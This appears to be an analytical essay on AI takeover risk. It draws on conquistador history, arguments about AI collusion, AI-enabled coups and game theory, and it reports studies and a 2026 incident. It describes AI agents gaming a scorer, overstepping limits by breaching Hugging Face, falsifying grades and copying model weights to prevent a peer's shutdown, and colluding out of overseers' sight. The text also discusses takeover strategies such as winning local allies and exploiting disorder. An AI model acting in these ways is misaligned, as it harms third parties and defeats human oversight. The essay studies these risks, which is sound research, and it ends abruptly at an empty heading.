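Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 167 or 168 soldiers. The empire had 10 million people, about 60,000 for each Spaniard, according to the introduction to James Blake Wiener's interview with Kim MacQuarrie, who wrote *The Last Days of the Incas*. An epidemic had struck the empire, and the emperor Atahualpa had just beaten his brother in a civil war. Atahualpa agreed to meet Pizarro, who ambushed him, took him hostage, extorted a huge ransom in gold and killed him. The Spaniards then marched on the capital, Cuzco, with local allies and took it in 1533, as Macmillan's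 *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* recounts. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet emperor, rebelled in 1536. He wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake Cuzco, and a guerrilla war continued until 1572.

Portugal planned to control the trade of the Indian Ocean by holding the places that ships had to pass, so its commander Afonso de Albuquerque sought ports rather than empires. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro had. In 1507 he attacked Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, with six ships and 460 men, but he didn't gain lasting control of it until 1515. In 1510 he took Goa, in India, with the help of a local captain named Timoji and his 2,000 men. The sultan of Bijapur drove him out, but he recaptured the city that November with about 1,700 Portuguese, although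 the defenders had some 200 cannon. In 1511 he took Malacca, on the route to China.

Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513. In March of that year, however, Albuquerque attacked Aden, which guards the entrance to the Red Sea, with 20 ships, 1,700 Portuguese and 800 soldiers from India's Malabar coast. The defenders held the city, losing about 50 men and killing between 100 and 200 of the attackers.

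### How a small advantage could bring rapid control

Kokotajlo argues that someone could take over the world without becoming stronger than everyone else combined. He points out that the conquistadors began with a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they attacked, and fought one another during their conquests. He had heard versions of the opposite view from several people, including Grace and Christiano. On that view, an AI that starts in one laboratory with little money would need almost god-like technology to take over.

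He accepts that technology was part of the explanation, but he considers the Spanish lead modest. Their hand-held guns took about two minutes to reload, and they fought mostly with swords. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He attributes the rest of the Spaniards' success to skill in strategy and diplomacy, gained from experience. Pizarro had interviewed Cortés, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs.

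In a talk later that year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as a process of persuading people to obey you. A would-be ruler wins a battle, gains allies and uses them in the next battle. If each new alliance doubled an army that began with 600 men, it would number 76,800 after seven alliances. One commenter compared this growth to an epidemic, because once an advantage passes some threshold, how far it spreads depends more on the size of the population than on the size of the advantage. The commenter added that the richest people aren't a million times cleverer or luckier than average, yet they own a noticeable share of the world economy. Another participant asked why, then, nobody has ever ruled the whole world. Large premodern empires seem to have stopped growing at around 60 million people, and the Mongol empire, which got well past that, broke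 up within a generation.

AI wouldn't need new weapons in Kokotajlo's version of a takeover. Better software for drones, cyberattacks, intelligence gathering and propaganda might be enough, if the AI had about the same advantage in cunning over its opponents as Cortés had over his. Kokotajlo concedes that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, but suggests that intelligence might make up for that. The Incas' ignorance is the part of the story least likely to recur, because both an AI and its human opponents could read about Cortés, and news of an attack on one country would reach the others long before the attacker did.

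### The size of the local armies

Recent historians think the question of how a few hundred Spaniards beat an empire rests on a mistaken premise. Dyck (2024) reviews eight books on these conquests in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* and calls the question misleading. One of the books, by Stefan Rinke, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the end of a larger war among the peoples of the region, in which the Totonacs and Tlaxcalans used the Spaniards for their own purposes.

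The numbers support Rinke. For the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Kokotajlo gives about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors, so local people made up about 99% of the army. Estimates of armies this large are very uncertain, and many of the allies carried baggage or filled gaps in the causeways so that the cavalry could cross. But even if only 8,000 of them fought, they would still have made up 89% of the fighting force.

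The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, so the two sides were broadly similar in size. In the discussion after his talk, Kokotajlo said he would have guessed from a list of the conquistadors' equipment that they could beat a force ten times their size. If so, 1,000 Spaniards were worth 10,000 local warriors, or a ninth of the strength of an army that included 80,000 allies. That may have been enough to decide an even war, but it is very different from the Spaniards beating an empire thousands of times their size on their own.

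Daniel would object that adding up strength in this way misses what the Spaniards contributed. Their infantry fought in tight, drilled formations that could hold off much larger forces, while a few horsemen broke up the enemy's ranks. At Cintla, early in the expedition, thirteen riders routed a huge force that was fighting the infantry. Allies could not replace the cavalry, and Daniel argues that without victories in battle, the Spaniards' diplomatic successes would have been meaningless.

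The Tlaxcalans could have ended the expedition themselves. HistoryNet describes a battle in which they soon overwhelmed the Spaniards and forced them onto the defensive until dusk. Their decision to ally with the Spaniards instead probably mattered as much as any weapon. They could not have known the outcome. The Spaniards were about 1% of the army that took Tenochtitlan, but they later broke their treaties and ruled the whole region, although Tlaxcala kept a favoured status. Human groups that ally with AI today could be taking a similar risk.

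### Disease and civil war

After readers objected that he had neglected disease, Kokotajlo added a caveat that his lessons held at least "in times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. Before starting the first, he posted predictions in a forum thread, *predictions questions about conquistadors*, and he later scored them. He concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50%. His best evidence is that Cortés controlled the Aztec emperor for months before the disease arrived. Smallpox also killed many of Cortés's Tlaxcalan allies, including some of their leaders.

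Kokotajlo scored the predictions himself, using William Prescott's nineteenth-century history, which belongs to the tradition that Dyck wants historians to abandon. Even so, nobody disputes that Cortés seized Moctezuma before the epidemic. The epidemic's effect on the following year, when the Spaniards recovered from a disastrous retreat and besieged the city, is much harder to judge. Kokotajlo's wide range reflects that uncertainty better than his decision to drop the caveat does.

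Kokotajlo accepts that disease and civil war had already reduced the armies Pizarro faced. He argues that invaders can often find such disorder, because they mainly need a local faction that wants to overthrow the strongest power. Pizarro was lucky to arrive when he did, but an AI that could hide and wait might choose its moment. It would also be immune to human epidemics, as most of the Spaniards were to smallpox.

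### How much stronger the Europeans were

*Empires of the Weak* (2019), by the political scientist Jason Sharman, questions whether Europeans gained rapid control at all. According to Peter Gordon's review in the Asian Review of Books, Sharman holds that until well into the eighteenth century Europeans outside the Americas had a few coastal ports at best, often only because the local ruler allowed it. When the Portuguese and the Habsburgs sent large armies to North Africa, they lost huge amounts of money and men. Sharman's article *Myths of military revolution* argues that innovations in European warfare played no part in expeditions overseas. It attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local allies and, above all, to Europeans' deference to powerful states elsewhere.

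This makes Albuquerque's record look less impressive. He took ports on the edges of rich land empires but never threatened most of their territory. One critic in Kokotajlo's forum thread added that the Portuguese achieved nothing notable in Japan and even less in China.

Sharman may go too far in the other direction. The New York Journal of Books review of his *Empires of the Weak* contrasts it with the work of Hoffman, who thinks competition among European powers gave them better guns and warships than Asian states had. Albuquerque had a small advantage on land and a large one at sea, where Portuguese ships could usually beat any others in the Indian Ocean. By the 1790s the British East India Company also had more revenue than any Indian power, which helped it defeat Mysore despite that kingdom's efforts to build a navy.

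Sharman treats the Americas as an exception because of disease. Gordon writes that the population there had already been decimated in the decades between Columbus's arrival and the conquests. That doesn't fit central Mexico, which smallpox reached the year after Cortés did. Even in the Americas, Gordon writes, the Spaniards took decades or centuries to gain real control. In the meantime they governed largely through local rulers and existing systems of tribute. Kokotajlo, replying to a similar objection in the forum thread, argued that what matters is the period when the defenders could still have expelled the invaders, even if the worst consequences came much later. By that standard, the Aztecs had lost by 1521. The date for Peru is less clear, since Manco Inca's rebellion three years after the fall of Cuzco came close to succeeding.

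If Europeans had little military superiority, the conquests of Mexico and Peru are more alarming only if an AI would also have whatever else gave the Spaniards their victory. An AI could not count on a civil war in the right place, for example. Kokotajlo argues that his conclusion is even stronger if the conquistadors had no advantage in diplomatic skill, but that argument depends on the same condition.

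### Whether the defenders caught up

The Aztecs began to adapt during the war. They dug pits to trap horses, and at Xochimilco warriors with improvised pikes stopped a cavalry charge and dragged Cortés from his horse, though his infantry and allies rescued him. Daniel, drawing on the historian Ross Hassig, explains that they went no further because retraining professional warriors to fight in close formation would have taken considerable time, and a dense formation would have been an easy target for Spanish guns. Tenochtitlan fell 28 months after Cortés landed and only about 15 months after the uprising that began the open war. The Spaniards adapted too, and many of them gave up metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

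The Incas had more time to adapt, and Dyck reports that they captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. But by the time of the great rebellion, four years after Pizarro's ambush, they had lost their capital and many Andean soldiers were fighting for the Spanish.

Other peoples had much more time. The Aztec and Inca empires fell quickly because the Spaniards could seize an emperor or besiege a capital, but nomadic and forest peoples stayed unconquered for centuries, as the historian Alistair Hennessy notes. According to Macmillan's *Ways of the World with Sources*, many peoples in the Americas eventually acquired iron, guns and horses. In East Africa, the Omanis took Mombasa and its European-style fortress from the Portuguese in 1698, two centuries after the first Portuguese ships arrived.

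Having the same weapons as Europeans was not always enough to defeat them. In 1570 Bijapur besieged Goa with a reported 100,000 men and 350 guns. The Portuguese began the siege with 650 soldiers and 3,000 militia and held out for almost a year, until the attackers gave up. Sharman argues that rulers who copied European methods often became easier to conquer, while those who fought irregular wars caused Europeans more trouble.

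People facing a hostile AI would start in a better position than the Aztecs, who had no horses or steel. Their own AI would be perhaps four to six months behind the strongest, as if the Aztecs had had slightly worse cavalry than the Spanish. In a conflict as long as the two-year one in Mexico, they would have time to reach the attacker's starting level. But the attacker's AI might keep improving during the conflict, while Spanish weapons hardly changed. The fate of the Incas also shows the danger of depending on one centre. If a country ran its payments and defences on a single company's models, a hostile AI might only need to compromise that company.

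### What three conquests can show

Kokotajlo expected critics to accuse him of picking cases to suit his argument. He answers that he knew only about Cortés and Pizarro when he guessed that there would be similar stories from the same period, and that he then looked for one and found Albuquerque. This is a fair test of whether Spanish and Portuguese conquerors were unusually successful at that time, but not of how often a small advantage leads to control, because he looked for conquerors rather than at all expeditions. The cases also aren't independent, since Pizarro learned from Cortés.

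When someone at the talk asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Counting those parties as failures alongside the three successes gives a success rate between 20% and 33%. Leaving them out, because they never met an empire, raises the rate to 100%. Counting every European force that had to settle for a trading post as a failure would push it far below 20%. Nobody in this debate has made a full list, and the rate would depend mostly on what counted as an attempt.

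The conquests are therefore good evidence against the idea that an AI must be stronger than the rest of humanity combined before it can rule. In them, one group gained control over another without a gap like the one between species, since the conquered could still negotiate, rebel and keep some privileges. They provide very little evidence about how likely such an outcome is. In each successful conquest, people already living in the region fought on the invaders' side, a condition that a planner could look for. In Albuquerque's failed attack on Aden, his only recorded auxiliaries were the 800 men he had brought from India.

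## One rival species or allies of human factions: the arguments

The chimpanzee argument puts every human on one side and every AI on the other, which excludes alliances like those the Spaniards formed with local peoples when they conquered Mexico and Peru. Carlsmith calls this the "second species" argument and considers it the most succinct reason to worry about AI. It holds that advanced AI would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than ours, and that this is frightening. He admits that the logic is far from airtight, but he likes the one-line version: "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans."

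### What the word "species" assumes

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* includes the premise that when humans and other animals want to use the same land, humans tend to get their way. Proponents who predict that AI will treat us similarly usually assume that AI systems share interests, see themselves as being on the same side, and act together against people. None of these assumptions follows from AI being more capable than we are.

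Humans never united against chimpanzees, however. Loggers wanted timber and farmers wanted fields, and they competed with one another while the forest shrank. A species-like gap can therefore exist even when the stronger side is divided, as long as few on that side have much reason to protect the weaker one. So competition among AI systems protects people only if some of those systems work for them.

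Rival companies and states build and own AI, train it to do what they or their customers want, and can run it against a competitor's AI. Anthropic already uses an automated monitor to screen what its own agents do. No group of chimpanzees had humans working for it, let alone humans it had trained and could switch off. If rival troops had each had their own humans, a troop would have worried mainly about the other troop's humans and about whether its own were loyal.

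### Why AI systems might not form a side

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Drexler (2019) objected to the usual picture of superintelligent AI as a single mind pursuing a goal. That picture began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He preferred to think of superintelligent AI as a collection of services, in which one system might design circuits, for example, while another looks for faults in the designs. The collection could be extremely capable even if no part of it had any plans for the world.

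Grace describes an economy in which some AI systems trade shares, some try to win elections for the Democratic Party, and some try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They plan and forecast, but they don't invent machines to control everybody's brains, because their jobs don't involve this. She also doubts that many goals make it worth taking over the world. For example, she would like some romance, and ruling the universe might help a little, but it would be so hard that she never considers it. Taking over would presumably be easier for an AI than for her, but nobody knows how much easier.

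An AI that pursued its goal without restraint would also have rivals among other AI systems. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, they are in conflict. So the usual reason to expect AI to fight humans over resources is also a reason to expect AI systems to fight one another.

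*Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* (Carlsmith, 2024) discusses Hanson's complaint that people who fear AI treat it as an alien out-group. In a comment under the essay, Matthew Barnett highlights Hanson's further argument that clever people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else, but don't, because they have different interests and hardly think of themselves as a group. Barnett expects the same of AI systems, even copies of one model. He criticises a well-known takeover story for using the name "Alex" both for a single copy and for all the copies acting together. He also argues that an AI trained to catch deception has no strong reason to join the deceivers, because it need not see itself as an AI facing "the humans".

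Barnett adds that plotters have to tell others about the plan, any of whom might expose it. Suppose every AI system that hears of a plot has a 5% chance of reporting it. If the systems decide independently, a plot among 10 stays secret 60% of the time, and a plot among 100 less than 1% of the time. If all 100 are copies that react identically, the plot stays secret 95% of the time, the same as with a single plotter.

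In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most selfish superintelligent AI. Rewards for informers could help. Suppose a system gets a reward worth 1 for exposing the plot, or a prize worth *k* if it and all the others stay silent. If each of the others has an independent 5% chance of informing, silence is the better choice in a group of 10 only if *k* is above 1.6, and in a group of 100 only if it is above 160. An AI that wanted a share of the world badly enough might still risk staying silent.

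Drexler concludes that people can readily prevent collusion among systems that only answer questions, and can therefore use very capable AI on safety problems. His conclusion is much less reassuring about agents that keep notes, message one another and work together for weeks, because each of these features makes collusion easier. Companies build such agents because they are more useful.

### Why they might

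Clever people are a doubtful comparison for AI systems, because clever people have less clever parents, children and friends, and nobody can copy, retrain or delete them. People can do all three to any AI system they control, and a deleted system can't pursue its goal, whatever it is. AI systems could therefore share an interest in weakening human control even if they agreed on nothing else.

Copies of one model have much in common, and rival companies' models may also have similar aims because they learn from largely the same text. But parties with the same aim aren't always allies. Two drivers who both want the last parking space are in conflict. Likewise, copies that each care about their own survival may be rivals, whereas copies that all want the same thing to happen in the world can work towards it without negotiating.

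AI systems with different aims might still strike a bargain that leaves people out, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear. The systems might be able to inspect one another's parameters and verify promises in ways people couldn't follow. Human rivals have made such bargains. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, competing European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa and invited no African ruler.

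A commenter under Grace's essay argues that if AI is better than a person, two AI systems will beat a person working with one, partly because they communicate faster. This argument considers only skill, but people also contribute the resources they own. Suppose two rival AI systems each control 45% of the world's military strength and people directly control 10%. Either system could outweigh the other with people's help, so both have a reason to ally with people. But an alliance between people and one system would have 55% against 45%, so a war would be risky, while the two systems together would have 90% against 10%. The systems would probably choose each other if each trusted the other to share the gains. If people controlled 60%, the two systems couldn't outweigh them even together. People are therefore much safer from an alliance between AI systems before they hand over their armed forces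 than afterwards.

AIs plotting together would also find it hard to trust one another. An AI that lies to its owners to seize power may not keep its word to its accomplices either, whereas people can offer an AI that informs on the others a contract that courts enforce. But the informer would have to believe that people will pay, and people would have to understand the accusation.

Another reader replied that Barnett was assuming there would be many reliably aligned AI systems. Without them, the reader thought, AI systems might not unite against us, but the result would look much the same to us. The example of the loggers and farmers supports this reply, since their rivalry did nothing to help the chimpanzees.

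### Trade instead of conflict

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AI systems a reason to deal with people through the law. They expect companies racing to build human-level AI to produce, by default, systems with goals that people don't want. They describe the resulting conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, although the fight would badly harm both.

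Suppose, using invented numbers, that peace is worth 3 to each side, a surprise attack is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and open war is worth 1 to each. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other side is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1 each instead of 3.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations already can. A right not to be needlessly harmed, like the one some animals have, would do little. Salib and Goldstein argue that economic rights would allow many small, mutually beneficial deals over a long period, and that the gains from trade far exceed those from war. They compare this to how economic ties tend to keep countries at peace.

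If trade adds 2 to the value of peace in the example, peace is worth 5 and neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Attacking is still the best response to an attack, though, so peace and war are both stable. Rights could therefore help maintain a peace that both sides already expect, but they couldn't make either side expect it.

The gains from trade also depend on what people have to sell. A modestly superhuman AI would gain from access to human factories, know-how and customers, but a much more capable AI might make everything it needs. If AI systems had rights, they could keep earnings that now go to their owners, which would gradually reduce the head start in capital that makes people worth trading with.

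Barnett (2020) predicts in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a forum thread he was still adding to in 2024, that AI systems with their own aims will themselves campaign for such rights, then take jobs and exchange their labour for property. He compares them with genetically engineered humans, who might become cleverer than everyone else but would mostly work within existing institutions. Carlsmith's reply to Hanson applies here too. He thinks Hanson assumes too readily that laws will still protect people once AI systems hold most of the hard power. A court can protect the weaker party only if someone is able and willing to enforce its rulings.

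### Loyal AI in few hands

AI that always obeys its owners would remove the danger of an AI conspiracy, but it would make human conspiracies easier. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, a report for Forethought, explain how a small group, or even one person, might use AI to seize a country. The argument has four steps:

1. Even dictators rely on human soldiers and civil servants today.
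2. AI that surpasses the top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence could do much of this work.
3. Leaders could make that AI workforce loyal to them alone, developers could give AI systems secret loyalties, or a few people could keep the most powerful abilities for themselves.
4. Those few could then take power without needing many others to agree.

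Forethought considers the leaders of top AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, and does not regard established democracies as safe. In *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Wiblin (2025) interviews Davidson about three routes to a coup. Plotters could turn an existing army against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power.

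Even with humans in charge, the gap in power between the group and everyone else could resemble the gap between two species, because the rulers would no longer need anyone else's cooperation. None of the steps requires AI far beyond human ability. The danger depends more on how much of the work in the army and the civil service AI does, and on how far the plotters' AI is ahead of everyone else's.

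Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several other parties. They want governments to supervise those projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that someone with a secret loyalty in one supplier's model would not control every critical system, unless the suppliers had all built on the same model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise treats takeover by humans as a separate danger from takeover by AI. It proposes spreading data centres and the essential parts of chip production across democratic countries.

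A coup might also end with AI in charge. A reader of *AI-enabled coups*, writing on the forum LessWrong, argues that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. An AI with aims of its own could then keep that power. The reader accepts that an AI handing power back would be evidence that developers had aligned it.

### Two states with comparable AI

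Suppose two rival states each hold 50 of the world's 100 units of wealth and have AI of about equal ability. If the AI on both sides obeys, each state has about an even chance of winning a war. If war destroys 40% of everything and the winner takes the rest, an attacker can expect to end up with half of 60, or 30, which is less than the 50 it already has. An attack raises the attacker's expected wealth only if *p*(1 − *c*) is more than one half, where *p* is its chance of winning and *c* is the share that war destroys. With 40% destroyed, the attacker needs a chance above 83%. If AI made surprise attacks so precise that war destroyed only 10%, a 56% chance would be enough, and a modest lead in AI might provide it.

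Rivalry also gives each state a reason to let AI command its forces and run its economy without waiting for human approval. Suppose a state that does this alone ends up with 70 and its rival with 30, because it acts faster. Suppose also that each state that hands over control runs an independent 10% risk of its AI turning on people, which would ruin both states. The table gives the expected result for each state, with state A's first.

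| | B keeps people in control | B hands over control |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people in control | 50 and 50 | 27 and 63 |
| A hands over control | 63 and 27 | 40.5 and 40.5 |

If the risk is below about 29%, each state does better by handing over control, whatever the other does, so both do it and end up worse off than if neither had. At 25%, each would still hand over control, although its expected result would fall to 28. Between 29% and 40%, each state prefers to do whatever the other does, so a treaty that both could verify might be enough to keep people in control. Above 40%, neither would hand over control. But this assumes the states know the risk. If they believed it was 10% when it was really 40%, both would hand over control, and each state's actual expected result would be 18.

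Whether comparable AI protects the two states also depends on what happens when one system turns on people. The other state's AI, if still loyal, might be able to contain it. The table below gives the chance that both states are ruined after both hand over control, again with a 10% risk for each.

| | The two systems fail independently | The two systems always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| One disloyal system ruins both states | 19% | 10% |
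| A loyal system can contain a disloyal one | 1% | 10% |

A second AI reduces the danger tenfold if it can contain the first and doesn't share its faults, but if it can't contain the first, two independent systems nearly double the danger. Containment also requires help from the rival government, which might prefer to watch its enemy collapse or to make a deal with the rebellious AI, as Tlaxcala did with Cortés.

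A state that trails its rival may be tempted to steal the rival's best model. The theft would close the gap in ability and restore the balance between them. But both states would then be running the same model, so a hidden flaw that turned one state's AI against people would probably turn the other's against them too.

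## Whether AI systems side with one another: tests and incidents

Arguments about collusion between AI systems depend on how the systems treat one another, and until recently people could only guess. Researchers have tested this in a few ways. In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked another company together.

One AI system might help another for at least three reasons. It may favour AI systems as a group, as some people favour their own nation. The two may be copies of the same model with similar assignments. Or they may share an aim that sets them against people. Only the last would make AI the rival species that the chimpanzee argument describes.

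### Preference for text that AI wrote

In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested whether language models that make decisions for people favour things that an AI has described. They took human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. The same five models then chose between the human and AI versions of each item, seeing each pair in both orders.

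In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) rebuilt the results from the study's public records. Every model picked GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges picked them 36% of the time.

If GPT-4 simply wrote better adverts, people should have preferred them too. Better writing does fit the results for scientific papers. In *AI-AI Bias*, an earlier version of the study, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) found that research assistants who had a preference chose GPT-4's abstract over the original about 65% of the time, while the models chose it 52% to 82% of the time. The sample of human judges was small, and research assistants aren't typical shoppers. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered a published criticism in *Reply to Yu et al* by pointing out that the human-written texts were real shop listings, real abstracts and Wikipedia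 plot summaries, and that sellers often hire professionals to write listings.

Some models also tend to choose whichever option comes first. Because each pair appeared in both orders, this tendency hides a preference more than it creates one. Suppose a model picks the first option regardless of content in 80% of cases and picks the AI text in 90% of the rest. It then picks the AI text 58% of the time overall (40% + 18%), which looks like a mild preference.

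Żatuchin also checked whether models favour their own writing over other models' writing. The table shows how often the models chose the AI text over the human one.

| What the text described | AI text came from the same model | AI text came from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% |
| Scientific papers | 60.5% | 61.5% |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% |

After combining the three sets, Żatuchin estimates that models favoured their own text by about 2 points, which could be chance. The test would have detected a 5-point gap 97% of the time, so any preference models have for their own writing is far weaker than the general preference for AI writing. The estimate comes from one researcher's preprint, but anyone can repeat the calculation from the public records.

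The models probably prefer a familiar style. Żatuchin cites research in which models acting as judges gave higher marks to text they found predictable, whoever wrote it. In other research, rewriting two answers in the same style removed a third to a half of a model's preference for its own answer. If style is the cause, a seller who asks GPT-4 to write an advert gets the same benefit as an AI seller would. Laurito and colleagues include people who use AI among those the models favour, so their result is better evidence of a disadvantage for people without AI than of AI systems siding with one another. They warn that paying for AI could become a kind of tax on taking part in a market, and that companies might reserve the best models for their own agents. The five models they tested are old by now, since the final runs date from January 2025.

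### Protecting another model from deletion

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses, describes what models do when a task requires shutting down or deleting another model. In one scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain told Google's Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server (Toback, *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, 2026). In another, an agent had to grade another model. Fortune (2026) reports that some agents pretended to grade accurately when they thought people were watching, but falsified the scores or secretly copied the other model's parameters to a different server when they thought nobody was.

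All eight models in the study protected other models in some way, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Some made deliberate errors in their work or changed system settings to prevent a shutdown. The news site DIGIT gives a rate of 99% without specifying a model or scenario, so that figure is safer to treat as a maximum than as typical.

Critics often object that the prompts in such tests invite the behaviour. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt never mentioned protecting other models, and that the agents learned about their relationship with the other model from documents they found during the task. But the researchers chose those documents, and a model trained on human stories might recognise the plot and act as a loyal friend would. OpenBrain is also the name of the leading AI company in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about AI escaping human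 control.

Models learn group loyalty from people. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 language models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models with no training beyond pretraining, and some of the others, favoured their own group and disparaged outsiders, as people do. A model with this habit might protect whatever a document describes as its partner. That partner could be another AI system, but if it were a human colleague, the habit would not set AI against people.

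Role-play can still do damage, because an agent that copies a file while playing a part has still copied it. The role-play objection mainly affects how far the results apply to ordinary work, where documents rarely describe a bond between two models. Laboratory tests can show that a behaviour is possible, and researchers can repeat them with one detail changed. For example, they could replace the other model with an equally valuable database to see whether an agent is protecting AI or just avoiding an irreversible deletion. But a scenario designed to bring out a behaviour can't show how often it happens elsewhere.

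### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents can exploit security flaws in software. It was not designed to test loyalty. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another, and turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The main independent account of what happened is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

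Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved by the permitted method. On 8 July an agent with one of these tasks found that it could leave messages where other agents would see them, and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems and took credentials, some internal data and private code.

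Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

### What the agents were after

The agents wrote out their reasoning before acting, which gives investigators some evidence of motive. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for the benchmark's answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues later concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could get it to accept cheating.

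By then the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers, but they believed the scorer would read the records of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. The attack resulted from this mistaken belief. OpenAI's scorer didn't read those records, so the agents could have handed in their answers for full marks.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

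| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain infrastructure or credentials for general use | 66 |
| To explore and see what turned up | 44 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To carry out work that another agent had assigned | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

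These reasons mostly fit copies pursuing the same sort of assignment. A reader of the blog Planned Obsolescence, where one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot", suggested a similar, simple explanation, that a system trying very hard to finish a task will find it useful to communicate, hide information and influence whoever marks the work.

But the assignment doesn't explain all of this. Each agent had its own run to complete, and many shared discoveries that could no longer help them. Some deliberately risked failing their own task so that others could learn from the result. Recruiters looked for agents close to the end of their budgets and pressed them to volunteer. One told a reluctant agent that its chance of scoring was already gone, but that its experiment would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent seems to have eventually agreed.

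This could be loyalty to AI as a kind, but training is a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI says it had trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration with other agents. Copies with that training might treat a request from another agent as a legitimate instruction, even on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. One OpenAI researcher suggested something similar to the investigators, but testing it was outside their scope. We can't tell from this incident whether the agents acted out of loyalty to AI or because they were trained to cooperate, since nearly every participant was a copy of the same model with the same training. A board that also included rival companies' agents, or people with the same impossible tasks, would have been more informative.

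There is very little evidence that the agents shared an aim against people. They tried to fool an automated scorer, and the reasons they gave for altering records of their own actions were about the scorer. They also often looked for ways around automated security checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare, weak examples of reasoning about hiding from people. They caution that their search could have missed stronger ones. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it.

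The agents knew that the attack went beyond their assignment, but this seldom stopped them. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The intrusion into Hugging Face was serious, but it did not require the agents to be hostile towards the company.

### How well they cooperated

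The agents cooperated better than a crowd of strangers usually would. One agent with a large budget divided the work into projects and, while it was active, sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Nine of 30 agents picked at random had received work that originated with it. Agents named owners for shared resources, set deadlines and let others veto risky steps. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. They also saw little sign of free-riding.

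The agents also made many mistakes. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another followed a suggestion to try an experiment and permanently crashed its own run, and the others then warned everyone not to repeat the experiment. Agents ignored requests to wait and announced patterns in the data that soon turned out to be false. After one accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. At least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

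The message board therefore doesn't support the idea that AI copies act as a single mind. Copies of one model misunderstood one another, got in one another's way and worried about impostors. They still worked together for several days, and their problems resembled the ordinary problems of a new organisation with 1,200 members.

### How the attack ended

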